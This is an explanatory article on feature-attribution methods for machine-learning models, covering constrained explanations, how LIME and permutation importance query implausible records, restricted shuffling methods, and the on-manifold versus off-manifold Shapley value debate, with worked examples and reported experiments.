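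Yu and colleagues tested the program on 62 versions of 24 public datasets and found an average of almost 2,000 short rules per dataset. They explained three kinds of model: decision lists (ordered series of if-then rules), boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small trees) and binarised neural networks (whose weights can take only two values). The table gives the average number of features in the shortest sufficient reason, first without the learned rules and then with them.

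| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (census incomes) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Reasons became shorter in all 12 cases, and by roughly half on the census data. With the extra rules, the average time per reason across all the datasets fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for the neural networks and rose from 80 to 82 for the boosted trees.

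Contrastive explanations instead got longer when constraints excluded impossible records. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if their values changed. For boosted trees on the census data, the average length of the shortest one rose from 1.10 to 2.13 features. Without constraints, changing a man's marital status to "married" might be enough to change the decision, even if the record still described him as unrelated to anyone in his household. The constraints may require his relationship status to change too.

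The learned rules also made popular explanation methods look much better. Yu and colleagues checked whether the features each method named guaranteed the decision. For LIME and for SHAP (a program that estimates Shapley values), they used the features whose scores favoured the decision. On the neural networks, the share of correct explanations rose from 8% to 48% for LIME, from 7% to 70% for anchors and from 59% to 95% for SHAP once records that the rules treat as impossible no longer counted as counterexamples. If the rules are right, this considerably weakens the case against model-agnostic methods, although about half of LIME's explanations were still wrong.

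But the rules are only regularities in the data, so a reason that depends on them may fail for an unseen record, just as a dataset-based reason may. A dataset-based reason is a constrained reason under the false constraint that only the records in the sample can exist.

Yu and colleagues report that the rules' average accuracy on held-out records was above 99%. This figure can hide inaccurate rules, because they measured accuracy over all the held-out records, and a record cannot break a rule that does not apply to it. A rule that applies to 2% of records and is wrong about half of them still scores 99%. Errors can also accumulate across rules. If a dataset has 2,000 rules and 1% of genuine records break each one, the average genuine record breaks 20 rules, and breaking one is enough to exclude it. The violations probably cluster in a small number of unusual records, so most people would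 be unaffected. Those affected would be people with unusual circumstances, for whom an explanation drawn from typical cases is already most likely to be wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A decision list first assigns a high income to anyone who is married, then a low income to any other man who is not a husband. For a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", the reason for predicting a low income is his marital status, relationship and sex. Yu and colleagues then add the constraint that every man who is "not in family" is separated, which is true in their six-row example table. This shortens the reason to relationship and sex. But a married man who lives apart from his family might also be "not in family", and the model would predict a high income for him.

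Their program can at least show which rules an explanation depends on. It tries dropping each rule in turn, as other programs drop values from a reason, and keeps only the rules that the guarantee needs. This leaves the user a small set of rules to inspect. For example, someone who knows a married man living alone can object to the rule about separation.

Showing the rules also restores the guarantee over the whole feature space. Any record that matches the reason and obeys the listed rules must get the stated decision. The full explanation may be no shorter, since some conditions have moved from the reason into the rules. But a reader who already knows that husbands are married doesn't need to read that fact in every explanation. This saves reading when the rules are common knowledge, but the benefit is doubtful if they are hundreds of patterns that a program found in a spreadsheet.

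### When an impossible record arrives

Even when a constraint is true of the world, the records that reach a model may break it. *Pregnancy-Related Clinical Codes in Unlikely Populations in Primary Care* reports that between 10 and 40 of every 100,000 patients in English general practice whose sex at birth was male had a recent code for pregnancy or delivery. In practices that used one brand of software, the most common of these codes among men and older adults was "knee presentation", which describes a baby emerging knee first. Some local templates for appointments about knee problems may include it by mistake. Staff may also enter a pregnancy code when a patient mentions that his partner is pregnant.

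Suppose a model returns 1 if f1 or f2 is 1, where f1 means that the record has a pregnancy code and f2 means that the patient is female. The constraint excludes (1,0), a male patient with a pregnancy code. For a man without such a code, the whole-space reason for a 0 is "f1 = 0 and f2 = 0". The constrained reason is just "f2 = 0", meaning that being male is enough. If a pregnancy code is then added to his record by mistake, the record becomes (1,0) and the model returns 1. The explanation is still correct for the records it was meant to cover, but it is wrong about what the model does with this one.

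A constraint can wrongly rule out a real record. A trans man may be registered as male and be pregnant, so the constraint "no pregnant men" holds only if the field records sex at birth. Whoever writes the constraint needs to know what the field means as well as the relevant biology.

A hospital or bank can prevent the mismatch by having its software check each record before scoring it and send back any that break a constraint. Staff would then correct the knee code, and the constrained reason would hold for every record the model scored. Without such a check, a developer testing how the system handles bad data needs the whole-space reason, and so does a patient whose record contains the error.

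This works only for rules that genuine records cannot break. The bank could safely query an application from a 20-year-old who reports 12 years in the same job. But if it enforced the learned rule that men living apart from their families are separated, it would send back correct applications from married men.

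## What goes wrong when a model is queried on implausible profiles?

A bank that checks applications before scoring them can keep impossible records away from its model, but a program that explains the model usually bypasses that check. It generates its own records, runs the model on them and builds the explanation from the outputs. Some of these records describe people who are very rare or could not exist. The model has learned little or nothing about such people, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation a refused applicant receives.

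### How two common methods make up records

LIME, which fits a simple model around one record, is among the most widely used explanation methods. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the article that introduced it, by the count of Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what its standard software does when every feature is a number:

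1. It splits each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training records.
2. To make an artificial record, it picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve fitted to the training values there.
3. It runs the model on many such records.
4. It gives each record the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features that have left the applicant's own bins and ν is an adjustable width.
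5. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs and reports the coefficients.

Step 2 draws each feature separately, so it can produce implausible combinations when two features are linked. Suppose the youngest quarter of the bank's customers are under 30, and the longest-serving quarter have spent more than 15 years in their jobs. One artificial record in 16 will combine the two, which is impossible for anyone who started work at 15 or later. The weights depend only on how many features have changed bins, so they don't remove these records. For our 34-year-old applicant with six years in her job, an artificial 20-year-old with 25 years in a job gets the same weight as a 50-year-old with 25 years. LIME draws the features one at a time even if users switch the bins off.

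Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on one feature across a whole dataset. A program computes the model's average error, shuffles one column of the table at random, and computes the error again:

*importance of feature j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the data intact.*

Suppose three customers are 22, 40 and 58 years old and have spent 2, 15 and 35 years in their jobs. Shuffling the years-in-job column might give the 35 years to the 22-year-old, which creates an impossible customer even though every value in the column is real. If two attributes follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.95, shuffling one of them puts about 65% of the records in the sparse outer region where only 10% of real records lie.

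### Why shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Statisticians knew by 2008 that permutation importance is unreliable when features are correlated. The usual explanation comes from Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021, first circulated in 2019). They argue that shuffling makes the model extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data, so the importance score depends heavily on what the model happens to predict there.

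Their main test uses ten features and a known formula:

*Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + noise.*

Each feature lies between 0 and 1. X1 and X2 are correlated, to a degree the experimenter can set, and the rest are independent. In random forests and neural networks, X1 and X2 ranked higher as their correlation rose, even though the formula still gave the first five features the same coefficient. This did not happen in linear models, which extend the same straight line into regions without data, so a feature's score depends only on its coefficient and its spread.

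A simpler case shows how a random forest goes wrong. Suppose the outcome depends only on X1, but X2 tracks X1 closely. A forest averages many decision trees, and because the two features are nearly interchangeable in the data, some trees split on one and some on the other. This hardly affects predictions for real records. But when X1 is low and X2 is high, a combination absent from the data, the trees give different predictions and the forest's output falls somewhere in between. Shuffling X2 creates such combinations and so changes the predictions, which makes X2 look important even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

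Neural networks have a different problem. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on the same data and found that their outputs varied much more away from the data than near it. Shuffling a feature can move inputs away from the data, where these fluctuations add error that is counted as the feature's importance.

They also tried a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data before measuring its error. They recommend this kind of retraining because the new model is never queried outside the region it was trained on. However, it requires retraining for every feature, and it measures how well a new model predicts without the feature, which may not be very helpful to a bank that wants to know what its present model relies on.

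*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether extrapolation has inflated a score. In its simulations, two correlated features scored far higher under free shuffling than under shuffling that preserved the correlation, while independent features scored about the same either way. A developer could run such a test before deciding whether to use a method that needs more computation.

### Restricting the shuffle

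Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three ways to keep the new records close to real ones.

Their GCMR method replaces each value with the point of the same rank on a standard bell curve, so a median income becomes 0. It then predicts the feature of interest from all the others and shuffles the prediction errors among the records, rather than the values themselves. It adds these errors to the predictions and converts the results back to the original units. A 22-year-old might get a few more years in her job this way, but hardly ever 35. An older method shuffled the errors without converting to ranks first, which could give her a negative number of years. The conversion keeps each new value within the range seen in the data.

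GKnock makes the same conversion, but replaces the column with a "knockoff", an artificial column built to relate to the other features as the original does. The remaining approach follows accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in dividing a feature's range into short intervals and moving each record's value only to the two ends of its own interval. Borgonovo and colleagues turn the resulting changes in prediction into two indices, one based on squared changes and the other on squared slopes.

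They tested all of these on the ten-feature formula, with 2,000 records and 50 repetitions. Because they knew the formula, they could calculate target scores in advance. The average squared difference between two random draws from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so an independent feature with a coefficient of 1 should score 0.167. When X1 and X2 are correlated, a restricted shuffle can change X1 only a little while staying consistent with X2, so X1's target is much lower.

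| | X1 and X2 | X3 to X5 | X7 | X10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Target score, no correlation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
| Target score, correlation 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.044 | 0.395 |

(The targets for X3 to X10 should be the same in both rows, since nothing about those features has changed. The rise of about 5% is presumably an estimation error.)

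With a correlation of 0.9, free shuffling still gave X1 and X2 scores near 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network, and higher scores for the random forest. GCMR and GKnock gave scores close to the new target for the linear model and the network, with more variation for the forest. The ALE index based on squared changes was far from the targets and ranked the features wrongly. The ALE index based on slopes gave X1 and X2 the same importance as X3 to X5, as if no features were correlated.

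These results are weaker evidence against free shuffling than they look. The linear model and the neural network had learned the formula almost perfectly, so their outputs were probably about right even in the corners with no data. A score of 0.167 is correct for a coefficient of 1. Only the forest's extra importance looks like an extrapolation error. The restricted score is lower for the other two models because it instead measures what X1 adds to the information already in X2. It ranks X1 below X7, whose coefficient is half as large. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticizes restricted shuffling in general because it can substantially underrate a feature that has a close substitute.

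The case against free shuffling is much stronger in the paper's test on Boston house prices, a dataset with 506 entries and 13 features. One of the models, a linear regression that included pairwise products of features, explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices. Yet shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled records than guessing the average price for every house would have done. Under GCMR, the score for ZN fell from 220 to 0.72, and the features for property tax and access to highways became the most important.

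The usual estimates of Shapley values also mix values from different records, and they went wrong on the same model. Property tax got a score of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0, both in thousands of dollars. The random forest was little affected because it averages prices from its training data and so can't predict one outside their range, whereas a product of two badly matched features can be enormous.

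GKnock still gave ZN a score of 54, 75 times the GCMR score. Real data come with no formula to show which score is closer to the truth. So restricting the shuffle reduces the problem, but the scores may depend greatly on the method used. A developer also has to decide which relations to preserve. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, lets the user preserve a feature's relations with all the other features, a chosen few or none, and offers several ways of generating the new values.

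### Rare records and impossible records

Artificial records can be rare, impossible or both, and fixing one fault may do nothing to fix the other. Burger measured the two faults separately, using a detector to find rare records and checking each record against stated rules to find impossible ones. The detector flags any record unusually far from its nearest real neighbours, with the threshold set so that it also flags about a tenth of real records.

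Preserving correlations makes artificial records much less unusual. In a breast-cancer dataset, the average radius and perimeter of a tumour's cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. The detector flagged 66.4% of the resulting records when Burger added independent noise to these two measurements, but 11.7% when the noise had the same correlation as the data. For radius and texture, whose correlation is only about 0.31, it flagged about 7% with either kind of noise.

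But correlated noise did not make impossible records less common. On the census data, 73.20% of records with correlated noise broke a physical rule, compared with 72.86% with the independent noise described earlier, because correlated noise still pushes many zero capital gains and losses below zero.

GCMR could run into a similar difficulty. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that its records follow the same distribution as real ones if the features depend on each other through a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal once each is converted to a normal scale. Unless the features are perfectly correlated, such a distribution gives every combination of values some probability, so a 20-year-old with 12 years in a job can be extremely rare but not impossible.

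The opposite also happens. Burger ran LIME's sampler on six census features and compared the records it generated with records made from the 150 nearest real records.

| Source of the records | Impossible | Flagged as unusual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest real records, resampled | 0% | 4.2% |
| Nearest real records, with every column shuffled | 0% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.2% | 35.9% |
| Other real records, for comparison | – | 10.1% |

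LIME produced very few impossible records here, mainly because the six features leave out capital gains and losses. But more than a third of its records were unusual, and a program that only checked the rules would accept nearly all of them.

Shuffling only among the neighbours did little harm, probably because they already resembled one another. But an explanation built from resampled neighbours may give too little weight to unusual people, since the detector flagged only 4.2% of the resampled records, compared with 10.1% of real ones.

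### What bad records do to the explanation

An artificial record can be both possible and plausible and still be too far away to help. In the experiment on a small artificial problem described earlier, Burger also scored the surrogates for skill:

*skill = 1 − (the surrogate's squared error ÷ the squared error of a constant guess).*

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving the same probability every time. Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the point being explained. About 78% of the noisy copies lay at least 0.7 units from that point, so these distant copies dominated the fit.

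In the census experiment, Burger kept the model the same and fitted LIME's linear surrogate for 250 people, first to resampled neighbours and then to shuffled ones. Shuffling one group of columns changed the feature with the largest coefficient for 16% to 18% of people, and shuffling all of them changed it for 20%. Some of this is chance, since just redrawing the neighbours changed the top feature for 8%. But the surrogates agreed with the model about equally well whichever records they were fitted to, with a mean squared error of about 0.0065 on nearby real people. The bank therefore could not have learned from a faithfulness score that its explanation depended on how the records were made.

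Less realistic records did not always give a worse fit either. At the exact record being explained, the average error was 0.034 with every column shuffled and 0.043 with the original neighbours. LIME's own sampler did much worse, with an average error of 0.089 at that record and a squared error on nearby people more than twice the others'. For 90% of people, its top feature differed from the one given by resampled neighbours. But its records were also more spread out and came from the whole population, so Burger does not attribute the difference to implausible records alone.

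### An audit with network protocols as the rules

Network traffic is a good domain for studying impossible queries because explicit rules determine which inputs are possible. An intrusion-detection model reads a summary of each connection and decides whether it is an attack. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of rule. Each value must be possible on its own, so a connection can't have a negative duration. Related statistics must be in the right order, so the longest packet can't be shorter than the average one. Fields that belong to one protocol must be zero under another, and a calculated field must match the numbers it comes from.

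One study tested three kinds of classifier on four public datasets and compared ordinary explanations with "protocol-aware" ones. The protocol-aware version of LIME picks a protocol, then draws the yes/no and category features from training records that use that protocol. It adds noise to the other features and repairs the result until it satisfies the rules. The audit also covered three other methods, but for some of them it changed only the reference records and did not check every query.

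El-Mahmoud and colleagues define a measure of how often a method's queries break the rules, but they did not log the queries and left the measurement to future work. The audit shows how much the explanations changed, but not what share of the ordinary queries was invalid.

The headline result concerns repeatability, which is how much the top features overlap when LIME explains the same record again. A score of 1 means every run gives the same set. In six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME scored 1, while the protocol-aware version averaged only 0.575. This suggests that the perfect scores came from the way LIME made its records and were little evidence about the model. But in each of the other six combinations, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable, and the average rose from 0.31 to 0.58. Over all 12, the average fell only from 0.66 to 0.58, a much smaller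 change than the headline result suggests.

The audit also compared each feature's score with the drop in the model's output when that feature was replaced by its average value. Making LIME protocol-aware changed the sign of the correlation between the two in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four for neural networks. In three of those four it went from positive to negative, which would normally count against the protocol-aware explanations. However, inserting an average value can itself break the rules, for example by making the longest packet shorter than the shortest, so the test can't show which explanation is better. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also changed the sampling and the repair step together, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from removing invalid records. For neural networks, the protocol-aware version of LIME took about 18 times as long.

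The paper's theorem is more conclusive than its experiments. If a method queries only valid records, it must give the same explanation for two models that return identical information on all of them, provided it makes the same random choices for both. The constrained reasons discussed earlier have the same property. If the method also queries invalid records, two models that treat all real traffic alike can get different explanations. A dishonest model owner could exploit this. For example, a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but switches to a harmless rule whenever a record looks artificial, and LIME would then mostly describe the harmless rule. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LIME can be detected and fooled this way.

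Even a low rate of invalid queries removes the guarantee. In Burger's six-feature test, LIME used 1,500 records per explanation, and about 0.2% of them were impossible, so each explanation had about a 96% chance of using at least one impossible record. A few such records among 1,500 will usually have little effect, but the theorem no longer rules out an effect.

Repair deals only with impossible records. A repaired record satisfies the listed rules, but its combination of values may still hardly ever occur, or may even be impossible for a reason that nobody wrote down. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish between records that obey the rules, records that resemble real data, and records that an actual sequence of packets could produce, but they enforce only the rules in their experiments.

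### When odd queries are useful

Implausible queries can be useful. Burger points out that someone testing a model's robustness may deliberately use hypothetical or unfamiliar inputs, and argues that they should say so. In the Boston regression, a score of 220 for ZN is a poor guide to what drives ordinary house prices, but it correctly shows that the model gives absurd answers when zoning doesn't match the rest of the record. A developer would want to know that before using the model in another city.

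Staying close to the data can also hide a fault. Hooker and colleagues note that if a model's output changes sharply at a value far from any observed record, methods that test the model only near real records will find no effect. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone over 75, but all the bank's past customers were under 70. An explanation based on those customers might suggest that age hardly matters. Yet a 76-year-old could still apply, even though such an applicant would be unseen and unusual.

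The difference between rare and impossible inputs is especially important in security. No real connection can produce a record whose summary values are arithmetically inconsistent, so a strange output for such a record may be harmless. But an intruder can deliberately send valid traffic that is extremely rare, and a filter that discarded every unusual record would prevent the analyst from seeing how the model handles that traffic.

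## Should feature importance reflect the model or the data?

Free and restricted shuffling measure different things when features are correlated, and Shapley values raise the same problem for a single prediction. To calculate how much an applicant's income contributed to her refusal, a program has to run the model as if some of her other details were unknown, using substitute values for them. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about what those values should be.

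### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the output that a subset S, or coalition, would earn on its own. The Shapley value of feature i is

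*φᵢ = the sum, over every coalition S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].*

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The factor in front of it is the share of the n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is feature i's average contribution over all orderings. The bank's five features have 120 orderings and 32 coalitions.

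Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The values must add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole team's earnings minus those of an empty team. A member who never changes the earnings gets nothing. Two members who always make the same difference get the same amount. If one game's earnings are the sum of the earnings in two other games, each member's value in that game is the sum of their values in the other two.

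The theorem leaves the choice of v open. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that different choices give very different scores, all of which are Shapley values. A model has no output for part of a record. Suppose the coalition contains only the applicant's age, 34, and her income. The model still needs her years in the job, her debts and her missed payments. There are two main ways to supply them:

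*Off-manifold: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the whole population.*

*On-manifold: v(S) = the average of f(X) over records that share the values x_S.*

The off-manifold method might fill in a 34-year-old customer's missing details from a 62-year-old who has spent 40 years in one job, and so run the model on a 34-year-old with 40 years in her job. The on-manifold method uses only details that are plausible for someone of her age and income. Many papers call off-manifold values "marginal" or "interventional", and on-manifold values "conditional" or "observational". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two kinds of values agree if the features are independent.

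### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much feature importance can differ depending on whether it reflects the model or the data. A dataset has two features, x1 and x2, which are always equal. Half the records are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The model is f = x1, which ignores x2, and the record to explain is (1,1).

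The average output is 1/2 and the output for this record is 1, so the two features share a difference of 1/2. In the off-manifold calculation, learning x1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, whether or not x2 is already known. Learning x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. In the on-manifold calculation, learning that x2 is 1 also reveals that x1 is 1, which raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first gets 1/2 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in one of the two orderings, so each averages 1/4.

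Real records all have x1 − x2 = 0, so a second model, g = x1 + 10(x1 − x2), gives exactly the same outputs as f on them. But the off-manifold calculation also uses g(1,0), which is 11, and g(0,1), which is −10.

| Model and method | v(nothing) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f, off-manifold | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| f, on-manifold | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
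| g, off-manifold | 1/2 | 6 | −4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | −5 |
| g, on-manifold | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For g, v(x1) is 6, the average of 11 and 1, because x2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two scores still add up to 1/2, but each is at least ten times that size in absolute value.

Both methods give questionable scores here. The on-manifold method gives half the credit for f's output to a feature that f never uses. The off-manifold method gives g scores of 5.5 and −5, although g's output on real records is always 0 or 1.

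### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue for on-manifold Shapley values. The off-manifold method splices together values from different people, which makes the model extrapolate, as free shuffling does. They regard this as the clearest reason to avoid the method. An explanation that depends on a model's behaviour away from the data can also be manipulated to mislead people.

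Their main test had a known right answer. They generated 10,000 records, 99% normal and 1% outliers, with 20 features each. Each record had a hidden value of 0 or 1. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy readings of this value. In an outlier, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual records, which picked out the outliers with 100% accuracy. Then they explained its output for the outliers. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave the first five features the five highest scores.

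Off-manifold explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two-thirds when it was highest. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. Off-manifold explanations do worse because splicing features from different records creates outliers. If a record's hidden value is 1, about half the records that supply its missing features have a hidden value of 0. The mixture has some features near 1 and others near 0, like a real outlier, so the forest flags it. The explanation then assigns some importance to features that had nothing to do with the original anomaly.

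This is good evidence for outlier detection, where the goal is to find which values break the usual pattern. But Frye and colleagues built the data themselves, so they could draw the missing features from the exact distribution, which a bank would have to estimate.

They also compared on-manifold values with importances measured in a much more laborious way. Using survey data on drug consumption, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. Ten features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so they trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's on-manifold values but not with its off-manifold values.

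The agreement has a mathematical reason. If a model's predicted probabilities are correct, its on-manifold v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, which is what an ideal model trained on only those features would predict. On-manifold values for an accurate model therefore show which features carry information about the outcome, but they are much less informative about how this particular model uses those features.

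### The case for explaining the function

Janzing and colleagues think on-manifold values measure the wrong thing. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers the program receives. A person's age limits how long she can have been in a job, but anyone can change either number in the program's input and leave the other alone. They say a feature's contribution should be the effect of such a change.

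In the notation of causal inference, this is the expected output given do(X_S = x_S), where "do" means that we set the features in S to these values rather than observe them. Setting an input gives no information about the other inputs, so they keep their usual distribution, and the result is the off-manifold v(S). We don't need to know how age, income and debt affect each other in the world, because the only causal relation involved is between the program's inputs and its output.

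According to Janzing and colleagues, the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its values as on-manifold. These were hard to compute, so the paper approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives off-manifold values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and that later attempts to improve it were a mistake.

They also ran experiments on linear models, in which off-manifold values came closer to the truth. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which in a linear model equals the off-manifold value. The experiments therefore add little to the argument and mainly show how far on-manifold values are from off-manifold ones.

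Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view from the axioms. They want a feature that the model never uses to score zero, a property they call Dummy. Shapley's axiom doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to v rather than f. In the small example, x2 changes the on-manifold v although it never changes f. They found the same thing in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten available features, but on-manifold values gave some credit to all of the other seven. This could cause trouble in a discrimination case. A lender might leave sex out of its model, as required, and then publish an explanation in which sex appears to matter.

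They also object that on-manifold values break the axiom about sums, so the explanation of a forest may not be the average of the explanations of its trees. This objection is weaker. The axiom fails in their example because they explain each component using only the features it uses. If every component is explained with the same list of features, the axiom holds, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

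The example does show that on-manifold values depend on which columns are included. If x1 were the only column, it would score 1/2. With one identical copy beside it, each column scores 1/4, and with ten identical columns each scores 0.05. The model is the same in every case. A bank could make income look unimportant by recording it in several ways. The off-manifold score for x1 stays at 1/2 however many copies there are.

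Another difficulty is that real data are sparse. If no other customer in the bank's files has exactly the applicant's income, only her own record matches it, and v jumps to her own output as soon as income joins the coalition. If all her values are unique, the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect, giving a patient's sex and body mass index identical scores. Counting nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be, and they found no clear way to choose this.

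They prefer to fill in missing features from one chosen reference record, a method they call Baseline Shapley. If the reference has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, which may suit someone who wants to know about the things she can change. They prove that only this method has a certain set of properties, including Dummy. But it still combines values from different records, so it would give g very large scores for a record of (1,1) and a reference of (0,0).

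### Why no method satisfies both sides

Frye and colleagues want two models that agree on all real records to get the same explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi want unused features to score zero. These aims conflict in the small example. A third model, h = x2, reads only the other feature but agrees with f = x1 on every real record. The first requirement therefore gives f and h the same scores. The second requires x2 to score zero for f and x1 to score zero for h. Both features would then score zero for both models, but each model's scores have to add up to 1/2.

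So a better formula can't settle the dispute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also found serious problems with both on-manifold and off-manifold values. On-manifold values require a further model of how the features are related, and off-manifold values require querying the model on out-of-distribution inputs. The paper treated these problems as an argument against using Shapley values to measure feature importance at all.

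### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think off-manifold and on-manifold values are both useful, and that the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the world that the data describe. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), which presents a method for explaining predictions of survival over time, off-manifold values concern what the model would predict if someone changed a feature, and on-manifold values concern what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature value.

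Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the model with a refused loan. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the off-manifold ranking. The on-manifold ranking was based on values that assigned importance to correlated features the model hardly used, so changing those features had little effect.

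The test was almost certain to come out this way, because off-manifold values measure the effect of changes like the test's, which set one input to its average and leave the rest alone. In a linear model, they show which single change has the largest effect. A real applicant can't always change one input alone. If she takes a better-paid job, for example, her years in her present job go back to zero. But the test shows that on-manifold values can point an applicant to a number that makes no difference to the bank's decision.

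Their example of being true to the data is the search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by on-manifold values found more of the 40 than ranking by off-manifold values. The biologist doesn't care which of several correlated genes the lasso picked, and would like all of them on the list for further testing.

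But on-manifold values don't identify causes. A gene that has no effect gets credit if it is active alongside one that does. A biologist can also get some of the same benefit by changing the model. Chen and colleagues found that an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, reflected the correlations better even with off-manifold values.

An auditor checking for discrimination may need both off-manifold and on-manifold values. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, a model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The off-manifold value for body mass index was zero, but the on-manifold value was not, because body mass index is related to the features the model uses. If the omitted feature were race, the off-manifold value of zero would correctly show that the model doesn't use it directly,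 while the on-manifold value could reveal that other features were acting as proxies for it. But a positive on-manifold value doesn't show whether a model uses race directly or uses a proxy.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, try to improve on this by adding causal knowledge. In a model of census incomes, the off-manifold values showed a stronger direct dependence on marital status than on "relationship", the field that records whether someone is a husband, wife or child. The calculation may have included implausible records, such as husbands who had never married. On-manifold values gave the two fields equal credit because they are closely correlated. Frye and colleagues then averaged only over orderings of the features in which age, sex, race and native country came first, since these can affect a person's marriage or job but not the other way round. This change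 raised the on-manifold score for sex from fairly small to the largest of any feature.

The result depends heavily on the assumed order. In the small example, if x1 causes x2, x1 comes first and gets the whole 1/2, but if x2 causes x1, x2 gets the whole 1/2, even though f uses only x1. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses causal knowledge, but it keeps all the orderings and counts both a feature's direct effect and its indirect effects through other features.

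Many people use whichever version their software provides. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, compute off-manifold values by default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that this version also dominates recent research. Chen and colleagues would approve in most cases, since they think people usually want to explain the model itself. But a biologist who accepts the default may get the wrong list of genes. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study state which version it used, which would at least let readers notice when the version doesn't suit the question.

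### Splicing only within a chosen region

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. (Blöbaum and Minorics had also worked on the paper with Janzing.) Their method makes spliced records in the off-manifold way, discards any that fall outside a chosen region Z, and averages the model's output over the rest:

*v(S) = the average of f(X), given do(X_S = x_S) and X in Z.*

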